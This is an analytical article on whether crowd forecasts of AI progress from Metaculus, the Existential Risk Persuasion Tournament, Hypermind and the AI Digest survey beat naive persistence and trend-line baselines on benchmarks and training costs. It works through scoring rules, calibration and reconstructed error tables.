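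Prieto found no relation between the crowd's score and the time from a question's close to its answer, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, the score could still fall by 0.7 for each extra year, which is as much as the crowd's average score. The number of forecasters on a question, which ranged from 25 to 100, also made no visible difference to the score.

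An earlier Metaculus series on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, had a much higher mean log score of 1.766. Its forecasters were AI safety experts and people with top records on the site, so a more select crowd may have raised the score. But only 11 of its numeric questions had resolved, and different ranges could again explain part of the gap.

Prieto's results on bias are more useful for a comparison with trends. For each question, Prieto looked at where the outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If a crowd is unbiased and as unsure as it should be, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of its distributions. The 69 outcomes together were consistent with this pattern, but the separate categories were not. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of publications. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators,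 but chance could explain that error. Pooling the questions hid these errors because they went in opposite directions.

Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, so the overestimates don't show that AI itself progressed less than the crowd expected. Some of the compute questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and a few of the top machines had no graphics chips at all. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth in a field. Prieto raises both problems, and adds that most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

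The errors were often large. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. Prieto found no obvious common cause for the biggest misses, and none looked like a good forecast spoiled by a surprise result the day before the deadline.

A crowd whose forecast was too low may have done better or worse than a trend line. Suppose the crowd expected a benchmark score of 50% and the result was 60%. A trend line at 45% would have done worse than the crowd, and one at 58% would have done better. Prieto did not calculate any trend forecasts, so we can't tell from the tournament's published results whether the crowd beat a trend line.

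### Metaculus's naive baselines

According to another 2023 analysis, Metaculus' AI forecasts performed close to chance. Muehlbacher and two colleagues replied for the site. They analyzed all 152 AI questions that had resolved by then and concluded that the forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines". Those 152 questions probably include many from the tournament, so the two analyses are not independent.

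Of the 152 questions, 64 were yes-or-no and 88 were numeric. Metaculus scored the yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It scored the numeric questions with CRPS, after rescaling each question's range to 0 to 1. Lower scores are better on both measures. Unlike Prieto, Metaculus averaged the scores over the whole time a question was open.

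| | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |

The Community Prediction is the time-weighted median of forecasts on the site. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result further from the middle to correct for crowds' usual caution. This helped on the yes-or-no questions but not on the numeric ones. According to Muehlbacher, this is because the crowd's worst numeric forecasts were already overconfident and the adjustment made them more so.

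The naive baseline is a forecast of 50% for every yes-or-no question and a flat distribution for every numeric question. Neither uses past values, so neither is a persistence or trend baseline. Metaculus did not publish skill scores, but the Community Prediction's skill scores relative to these baselines, calculated from Metaculus's figures, are 0.17 on yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on numeric ones.

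The dispute about chance was mostly about the yes-or-no questions. The critical analysis had found a Brier score of 0.237, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of questions, and that 0.207 for the full set is much better than it looks. A forecaster who correctly gives an event probability *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1−*p*). This equals 0.207 when *p* is 29% or 71%, and is higher (worse) for any *p* in between. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

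This is good evidence that the crowd wasn't just guessing. The evidence is even stronger on the numeric questions. When Metaculus resampled the 88 questions, the crowd scored as badly as the flat distribution less than 0.1% of the time.

But a crowd can do far better than guessing and still score worse than a trend line. In the earlier invented example, a benchmark's record is 60% and the logit line predicts 77% for the next year. Suppose the crowd expects 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a third forecaster expects no change, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The question's range is 0 to 100%, and the record reaches 77%.

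| Forecast | Density at the outcome, relative to flat | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat distribution | 1.0 | 0 |
| No change | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Crowd | 3.1 | 1.14 |
| Logit line | 5.0 | 1.62 |

The crowd easily beats the flat distribution but clearly loses to the line. Even the forecaster who expected no change beats the flat distribution, despite missing by 17 points. On many benchmark questions, a forecaster can beat the flat distribution just by knowing the current record and avoiding overconfidence. If the record had reached only 70%, the crowd would have beaten the line too, but its win over the flat distribution would have been much the same, with a log score of 1.38.

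Metaculus' average for the numeric questions also doesn't show whether the Community Prediction beat persistence. Scored as a single number, persistence would have matched the Community Prediction's 0.096 if the quantities had ended, on average, 9.6% of the range away from their latest known values, which is just under ten percentage points for a benchmark question with a range of 0 to 100%. Checking whether persistence did better or worse than this would require the latest value on each day of forecasting for all 88 questions. Testing a trend baseline would also require the earlier values.

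### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was designed to test whether people who disagree about threats to humanity can change each other's minds. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, all forecasts became final on 31 October 2022, which gives a baseline a clear cutoff date for its data.

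By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts for these questions with those of two algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extrapolates the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm.

The participants did much better against the public than against the algorithms. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. A comparison with the public alone would have given a much better impression of the participants' skill.

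Crowds can also forecast better than their members' individual results suggest. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would put the median forecast around the 84th percentile of participants if individual scores follow a bell curve. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this crowd forecast beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

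Taking the median cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps errors that everyone shares. Most participants expected too little progress in AI, so the median did too. The table shows the probability each group gave to each of four outcomes. The first three involve benchmarks: MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. The fourth outcome is that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

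| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views on the threats themselves, and the same may have been true of their views on AI progress. These results don't show that experts are generally better at forecasting AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's contests, experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

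Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI must therefore have been roughly balanced by questions where they did worse. For example, both groups expected too much progress on two climate technology questions, and the experts were further off on each. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

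### Why the pooled result is hard to apply to AI

The trend algorithm's success comes closer than any other result in either body of evidence to answering the question for AI, but it depends heavily on the other questions in the set. The Forecasting Research Institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly and kept to their trends.

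Unlikely events can make a no-change rule look better than it is. If 20 questions are about independent events that each have a 3% chance of happening, there is a 54% chance that none of them happens. A rule that always assigns 0% would then get a perfect Brier score and beat a forecaster who correctly said 3% every time. The forecaster wins if even one event happens, but it would take many more questions to show which of them was better.

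Frontier records in AI usually move a lot over a few years, so we can learn little about them from a result that comes from quiet years in nuclear and biological weapons. Slow variables are a closer match for the trend rule, but they are also easier to extrapolate. If a quantity has grown by 2% a year for a long time, any reasonable trend line gives nearly the same forecast, whereas on a new AI benchmark the forecast depends on the time window and scale chosen for the trend line.

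Pooling could hide a crowd win on AI or a heavy loss. Suppose that ten of the 38 questions were about AI, and that the crowd's average error across the whole set was 8% larger than the trend algorithm's. This could happen if the crowd's errors were 20% smaller than the algorithm's on AI and 18% larger on everything else. It could also happen if they were 50% larger on AI and 7% smaller on everything else. (The numbers are invented and assume that the algorithm's average error was the same on both kinds of question.)

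Separate results for the AI questions would settle this, but the institute's summary gives only the pooled comparison with the algorithms. It also omits the trend rule's window, scale and starting value. Choices like these changed the forecast by up to a factor of ten in the compute example above. It is also unclear how a trend rule would apply to a question about a rare event. It might use the frequency of past events, or it might predict that nothing will happen, which would make it the same as the no-change rule.

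The institute did not publish a comparison with the no-change forecast for the AI questions, but the published probabilities allow a partial reconstruction. Presumably each probability for a benchmark is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. All of them are below 50%, so both groups' medians must have been below the actual scores. If those medians were also above the records of October 2022, the crowd was closer to the outcome than the no-change forecast on all three benchmarks. The crowd also did better on the Olympiad, since even a 2.3% chance of gold was closer to the outcome than the no-change forecast of zero. The no-change algorithm's good results must have come from other questions.

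It is still unclear whether the crowd beat the trend on these benchmarks. The crowd's forecasts were too low, so they could beat a trend line only if the line was even lower or overshot by more than they fell short. Participants may have expected less than the trend on AI more generally. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows that they forecast spending growth of at most about 20% a year, when Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Saying more would require the benchmark histories up to October 2022.

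The small number of questions is a further problem. Suppose the difference between the crowd's score and the trend algorithm's has a standard deviation of 1 across questions. With 38 independent questions, the average difference would have to be about 0.33 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with ten, about 0.7. A crowd could have a useful advantage over the trend and still fail to show it in a set this small. Results on AI benchmarks aren't independent, so the effective number of questions is even lower for them.

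For these reasons, the XPT result seems best read as failing to show that the crowd beats the trend on a mixed set of questions. It still gives some reason to doubt that crowds have a large advantage in general, because a crowd that was far more accurate than a trend line on most subjects would probably have scored clearly better even with 38 questions, unless rare events dominated the set.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

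The organisers of the XPT hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on long-run risks to trust. If the most accurate participants had also been the most worried about AI, for instance, their worry would have deserved more weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks up to 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

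A real correlation between skill and beliefs could have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation is significant only if it is above about 0.15 or below about -0.15. Luck also strongly affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If lasting differences in skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.15. The institute says only that short-run accuracy provides limited evidence so far about whose long-run views are more credible.

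*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that people may be well calibrated on precise short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by a given year, but poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones, such as when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. Similarly, a trend line that predicts next year's benchmark record well can't be used to predict when AI will reach human-level intelligence until someone decides what value on the line would count.

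The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a test over about eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts' log score will be better by 2.2. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by only 0.08, so it would take about 26 such questions resolving no to offset one resolving yes.

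## Have crowds beaten simple baselines on benchmark scores?

The tournament results above either pool AI benchmarks with other subjects or use a flat distribution as the baseline. Two other sets of forecasts allow a more direct test. Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the 2021 Hypermind contest and followed it up for two years, and the website AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025. Neither Steinhardt nor AI Digest scored the crowd against persistence or a trend line, so the comparisons below are reconstructed from the forecasts and results they published. Hindsight could not have influenced some of the trend forecasts, because researchers published them before anyone knew the outcomes.

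### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. The other two test computer vision. One measures how well systems recognise what happens in a video, and the other measures how well they classify images altered to fool them.

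| Benchmark | Crowd forecast | Result | Crowd error (points) | Persistence was closer if the 2021 record was above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 12.7% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 | 57.1% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 | 73.0% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 | 62.8% |

The record on MATH was 6.9%, so persistence, which predicts no change, missed by 43.4 points. The crowd was closer, but it still missed by 37.6 points, which is too large an error for the forecast to be much use.

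The record score on MMLU depends on which systems were eligible, since the rules excluded any that had trained on MMLU's own data. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists scores including 53.9% for a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 48.9% for UnifiedQA. Both are below the crowd's forecast of 57.1%, so the crowd beat persistence whichever of them was the record. It almost certainly beat persistence on video recognition too, because it would have lost only by forecasting a fall in the record. Progress was slower than the crowd expected only on altered images, where persistence wins if the record rose by less than 3.8 points during the year.

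The crowd won on MATH only because Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. Until then, the record had been about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, persistence would have been almost exactly right and the crowd about six points too high.

MATH had only one published record in August 2021, so no one could have estimated a growth rate for it. MMLU had slightly more history. GPT-2, released in February 2019, scores 32.4%, so the record had risen in 30 months by 16.5 points if UnifiedQA held it, or by 21.5 if the fine-tuned GPT-3 did. Continuing at that pace until the end of June 2022 gives 55% or 61% respectively, on both the raw and the logit scale. The actual result was 67.5%, so the crowd's forecast of 57.1% was closer than the trend line if the fine-tuned GPT-3 was ineligible for the record, and further away if it was eligible.

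The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Hypermind capped the width of distributions and offered small prizes, which could explain some of the error but can't explain most of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his own interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 using a tool without the cap. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

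The contest's forecasts for later years had the same problem. In 2021 the crowd expected a MATH score of 21% in June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%. The crowd missed by 49 points, while a forecast of no change from 2021 would have missed by 63.

We can't generalise much from this. *Personal Forecasting Retrospective 2020 2022* argues against updating strongly on so few data points, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus' AI questions found weak evidence of the opposite error, with the crowd expecting more progress than occurred.

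### A trend line published in advance

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, along with the trends he had considered. Metaculus and Hypermind had new crowd forecasts for the same date, which gives two crowds to compare with the trend.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (record in June 2022) | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | about 82% |
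| Trend at Steinhardt's estimated rate | 85.1% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | about 86% |

Steinhardt calculated the trend forecast for MATH himself, from a gain of about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. For MMLU, he estimated a gain of 1.2 points a month, and the 82% is the record plus a year of gains at that rate. The MMLU result is approximate because it is inferred from where it fell in his forecast distribution, at the 66th percentile.

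On MATH, both crowds clearly beat the trend line. Metaculus missed by 4.4 points, Hypermind by 5.5 and the trend line by 15.5. Other ways of extrapolating the trend do even worse. The record rose from 6.9% at the end of June 2021 to 50.3% a year later. Repeating that change over the next year gives 94% on the raw scale and 93% on the logit scale, about 24 points too high.

Steinhardt also doubted the trend line, because progress on other datasets had often slowed after large early gains. He guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace. That gives 71%, which is 1.4 points above the result and closer than either crowd's forecast. The 60% was a judgement, so this isn't a naive baseline. But someone could have estimated a typical slowdown from older benchmarks and used it in a fixed rule, and the crowds might not have beaten that rule.

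The crowd's win on MATH also depended on the contest's rules. The 69.6% came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics. A better way of picking the final answer from many attempts, described in the same paper, raised the score by about ten points to about 80%, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's line would have missed by 5 points and the Metaculus crowd by 6. The rules also barred calculators. In another paper, from August 2023, after the question had closed, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool that runs code, within a point of the line.

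For MMLU, the trend forecast depends mostly on the period used to measure progress. Steinhardt measured gains of 7.5 points over 3 months, 11.1 over 14 months and 16.1 over 17 months. Extending these rates for a year from the record score at the time gives 98%, 77% and 79%. He wasn't sure which period was best, so he chose a rate in between. This gave 82%, which was about as close to the actual score as the Metaculus crowd's forecast. He also projected 89% if progress didn't slow down, starting from 74.2%, the score he expected from combining two existing models. The Hypermind crowd missed by about 14 points, more than any of these extrapolations.

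Forecasters may also have information that is missing from the past scores used to extrapolate a trend. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament skipped the MMLU questions after learning GPT-4's score months before it was public. If others in that position did answer, part of a crowd's accuracy on MMLU came from inside information.

### Which crowd did best?

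When the 2023 results were in, Steinhardt (2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*) compared his own forecasts with those of Hypermind, Metaculus and the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

The middle of this ranking is less certain than the ends. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt had no outcomes for its forecasts and used Metaculus' latest forecasts for 2024 instead. These gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH the chances were 25% and 15%. All four should have been about 5%. But judging other groups by a Metaculus forecast favours whoever agrees with Metaculus, and Steinhardt also had the final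 say on ambiguous MATH results. Later results support him on one point, that both of the tournament's groups expected too little progress on these benchmarks.

Hypermind ranks low mostly because of MMLU. Steinhardt judged its MATH forecast better than Metaculus's, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. Its median was slightly further off, so here too the ranking depends on the choice of score.

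### The AI Digest survey

By late 2024, language models had become much better at using tools, and the AI Digest survey asked mainly about benchmarks that test this. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked for the best score by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Two of them, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, came up earlier. The other three are SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub; Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions; and OSWorld, which has 369 everyday computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet.

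The participants expected faster progress than most people do. Epoch AI reports that half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Such a crowd has an advantage in a year of fast progress, so the result might not hold in a slower one. Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) also mentions that some well-known researchers shared their forecasts publicly, so the answers were not fully independent.

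The table uses the starting scores listed in the survey after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The errors are calculated from the medians and results that Epoch AI published.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Persistence error | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47.0 | 20.0 |
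| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16.7 | 0.7 |

The crowd was closer than persistence on all five benchmarks. On the four that use percentages, its average error was 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for persistence, which gives a skill score of 0.67. On the logit scale the skill score is 0.61. The only close case is SWE-bench Verified, where persistence has the smaller error on the logit scale, 0.51 to the crowd's 0.55.

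That reversal disappears with the correct starting score. Binksmith and colleagues later decided that o3's 71.7% didn't count, because it was the best of five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. The eligible record had risen from 55% to 62% in December 2024. Starting from 62%, persistence misses by 18.9 points and loses to the crowd on both scales. The organisers also didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% on Cybench with OpenAI's o1 model, so they told participants that the record was 35%. Starting from 45%, persistence misses by 37 points, still nearly twice the crowd's error.

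It isn't obvious which starting score is fairer. On SWE-bench Verified, a baseline that starts from 62% forecasts the right quantity, but many participants had seen the wrong figure, 71.7%, and presumably used it. Starting the baseline from 71.7% gives it the same information as the crowd, while starting it from 62% measures how useful each forecast was. The crowd beats persistence with either starting score, except on SWE-bench Verified.

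Some of the results are also uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the crowd's error. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, so scores from before and after the update are hard to compare. The RE-Bench result is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other new models might have scored higher.

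### How o3 changed both sides

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. It raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered by then. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement (roughly 10%) was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards (roughly 50%) was about 10 points too high.

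The pooled median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it matched neither group's view. Persistence, which assumes that the record each group knew about would stand, missed by 38.7 points for the group that forecast before the announcement and by 16.7 for the group that forecast after it. Against those baselines, the early group had a skill score of about 0.2 and the later group about 0.4, compared with 0.96 for the pooled figures.

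FrontierMath's starting score and its result also came from different evaluators, with OpenAI measuring the 24% and Epoch AI the 40.7%. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so the gain during 2025 was 22 points using only Epoch AI's scores, instead of 16.7.

We can estimate what the result would have been if OpenAI had measured both. The odds of a correct answer were 1.37 times as high in OpenAI's test of o3 as in Epoch AI's. If the same factor applied a year later, 40.7% on Epoch AI's test would be about 49% on OpenAI's. The later group's median of roughly 50% would then have been very close, and the pooled median about eight points too low. This estimate is rough because the factor comes from one model, but part of the later group's apparent optimism may come from the change of evaluator.

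Not every crowd beat persistence on FrontierMath. In early 2025, the 15 Metaculus forecasters had a median of 65.7%, even though they already knew about o3. If their question resolved at the same 40.7%, they missed by 25 points, while assuming no progress from 24% would have missed by 17. Their later median of 42.4% was much better, but by then they had more recent news. Metaculus also hosted other questions from the survey, but too few people answered some of them to make a useful crowd. *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows only three forecasters for RE-Bench.

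### Trend lines for the 2025 questions

A month after the survey closed, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gave trend forecasts for three of the five benchmarks. These were for January 2026, close enough to compare with the survey's forecasts for 31 December 2025.

They first fitted a straight line to the best ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and extended it to future release dates. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score. The result is still a straight line on the logit scale, but the pace of progress comes from the ratings, which have a longer history than the benchmarks. This partly solves the problem of young benchmarks, but it assumes that the link between ratings and scores will hold.

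They also made two versions of the forecast. One used scores from a single simple agent program that they ran themselves, and the other added the best publicly reported scores. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their program and 62% with the best public one. The survey asked about the best score by any system, so the version with public scores is the fair comparison where it exists.

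For SWE-bench Verified, that version predicted 87% (85% in another passage of the same paper), and the crowd predicted 88%. The result was 80.9%, so the trend forecast missed by 4 to 6 points and the crowd by 7. For Cybench, the trend forecast was 66%, which missed by 16 points, while the crowd missed by 20. The trend forecast was slightly closer on both benchmarks, but Pimpale and colleagues may have seen data from the weeks after most participants had answered.

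On RE-Bench, the crowd forecast 1.1 and the trend forecast was 0.73, while the actual score was 1.13. This comparison may overstate the crowd's advantage, because the trend forecast relied on scores from METR, which had put little effort into getting the most out of the models, and there was no version using the best public scores. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score earlier than expected but within the interval.

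A simpler line through the survey's own figures does much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39 in its original version of June 2024 and 0.61 in the updated version of October. The record rose by 0.22 in the second half of 2024, and another year at that pace gives 1.05. A logit line with the ceiling at 1.82 gives 1.15. The errors, 0.08 and 0.02, are about as small as the crowd's 0.03. But this line relies on a single change over six months, and Anthropic could easily have released its new model a few months later.

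OSWorld's history was also short. The best score was 12.24% when the benchmark came out in April 2024 and 24.5% in December. Extending that trend for another year gives 43% on the raw scale and 53% on the logit scale. The crowd's forecast of 60% was closer to the actual result of 72.6%. But if the 24.5% score was already two months old in December, a line drawn between the dates of the two records covers the same growth in six months instead of eight. On the logit scale, that line reaches 70% by the end of 2025, ten points closer to the result than the crowd's forecast. Using the best score at fixed dates is the better method, but a careful analyst could have chosen the other one before seeing the result.

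The two dated SWE-bench Verified records that Binksmith and colleagues give are less than a month apart, too close to extrapolate a trend from. Gaining seven points every month would give an impossible score of 146% after a year. The two FrontierMath records, 2% and 24%, are also only weeks apart. Applying OSWorld's rate of improvement to FrontierMath's starting score of 24% gives 53%, which is close to what the later group of participants expected and about 12 points above the actual result.

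The crowd forecast and the trend line were both too high on SWE-bench Verified, as were other forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that its scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Persistence would have missed by 2.5 points, while the scenario missed by 10.5. This was one team's forecast, not a crowd's, but it shows that persistence can be more accurate for a frontier record over a few months. There may have been little room left for improvement. Across all of Epoch AI's tests, models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a forecast of 88% required a single system to do better than all of those models combined.

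### How sure were the forecasters?

Participants in the AI Digest survey could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and roughly two in five did. Epoch AI calculated how many of these intervals contained the result.

| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
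| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

Across all five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. These are individuals' intervals, though, so the share isn't directly comparable with the first year of the Hypermind contest, which looks far worse because two of four results fell outside the 90% interval for the crowd as a whole. The 684 intervals also cover only five results, so they are far from 684 independent tests. If one strong model had raised all five scores by another ten points, the share of intervals containing the result would have changed on most of the benchmarks at once.

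We can't use the intervals to compare the crowd with a trend line on the log score or CRPS, because nobody combined them into a crowd distribution. Pimpale and colleagues published intervals for their trend, but these cover the date at which a system would reach a given score, not the score at a given date.

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have since run the survey again. The 2026 edition closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions cover the whole year, so there are no final results yet. It could provide a cleaner test if someone sets the trend rules using only data from before that date.

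### The crowd against every line

The table below lists the cases where at least one trend line was possible. It shows the crowd's error and the range of errors from the trend lines above, in percentage points except for RE-Bench. It leaves out lines based on changes within a few weeks. It also leaves out Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for their simple agent program where a better match exists.

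| Question | Crowd error | Trend error | Closer to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 10 | 6 to 13 | Depends on the line |
| MATH, June 2023 (Metaculus) | 4 | 15 to 24 | Crowd |
| MATH, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 6 | 15 to 24 | Crowd |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Metaculus) | about 4 | 3 to 12 | Depends on the line |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | about 14 | 3 to 12 | Trend |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 7 | 4 to 6 | Trend, narrowly |
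| Cybench, end of 2025 | 20 | 16 | Trend, narrowly |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 13 | 3 to 30 | Depends on the line |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.40 | Depends on the line |

The crowd beat every trend line only on MATH in 2023, right after Minerva's 43-point gain. Human judgement had a clear advantage there because forecasters could see that the gain was exceptional and should not be expected again, which a line through two records could not take into account. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the crowd did slightly worse than the trend forecasts, which drew on a longer history of ratings.

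These nine rows are much weaker evidence than nine independent tests. Two pairs of rows share an outcome, GPT-4 produced both 2023 results, and one crowd made all four 2025 forecasts. The margins on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are so small that the release of one more strong model in late 2025, or one fewer, could have reversed them. Crowds have usually beaten persistence on these benchmarks, often by a wide margin, but nothing here suggests that they consistently beat a sensible trend line.

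## Have crowds beaten simple baselines on compute, revenue and public attention?

A forecast of a benchmark score can't be wrong by more than 100 points, but a forecast of spending or revenue can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the errors below are given as factors. A forecast of $50 million has an error of 2 whether the outcome is $100 million or $25 million. Ranking forecasts by this factor gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute error of their logarithms.

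The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with no-change and trend rules, but only across all 38 resolved questions combined, so the results don't show how the crowd did on AI spending. The comparisons below are reconstructed from published medians and results, though Epoch AI made its own rough comparison for revenue.

### The cost of the largest training run

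Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports median forecasts of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. About a third of these experts worked in fields other than AI or existential risk.

Both medians were much too low. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) had its first result, $178 million, by December 2024, so it presumably covers 2023. If the record for 2024 was at least as high, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of at least 5 and the experts' by a factor of at least 3. The two questions may count costs somewhat differently, but probably not enough to explain such large errors.

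The simple rules available in October 2022 did even worse. Hadshar quotes participants' comments that contain most of the figures needed to apply these rules. One team thought costs had stayed at about $10 million for years, because Google's PaLM (2022) cost roughly as much as AlphaZero (2017). Another put the cost of GPT-3 (2020) at only $4.6 million. That team also cited an older trend, under which the largest experiment should have cost at least $200 million by 2021 and would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024.

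| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Amount | Error against $178 million |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | about $10 million | 18 (too low) |
| Line from GPT-3 through PaLM | about $31 million | 6 (too low) |
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 5 (too low) |
| Experts | $60 million | 3 (too low) |
| Older trend | $200 billion | over 1,000 (too high) |

The line from GPT-3 through PaLM isn't a very good rule, because it uses only two points and GPT-3 didn't set a cost record if AlphaZero had already cost $10 million. In that case, a line through the records would have been flat and given the same forecast as persistence. Both crowds beat every rule in the table, but the superforecasters only just beat the two-point line.

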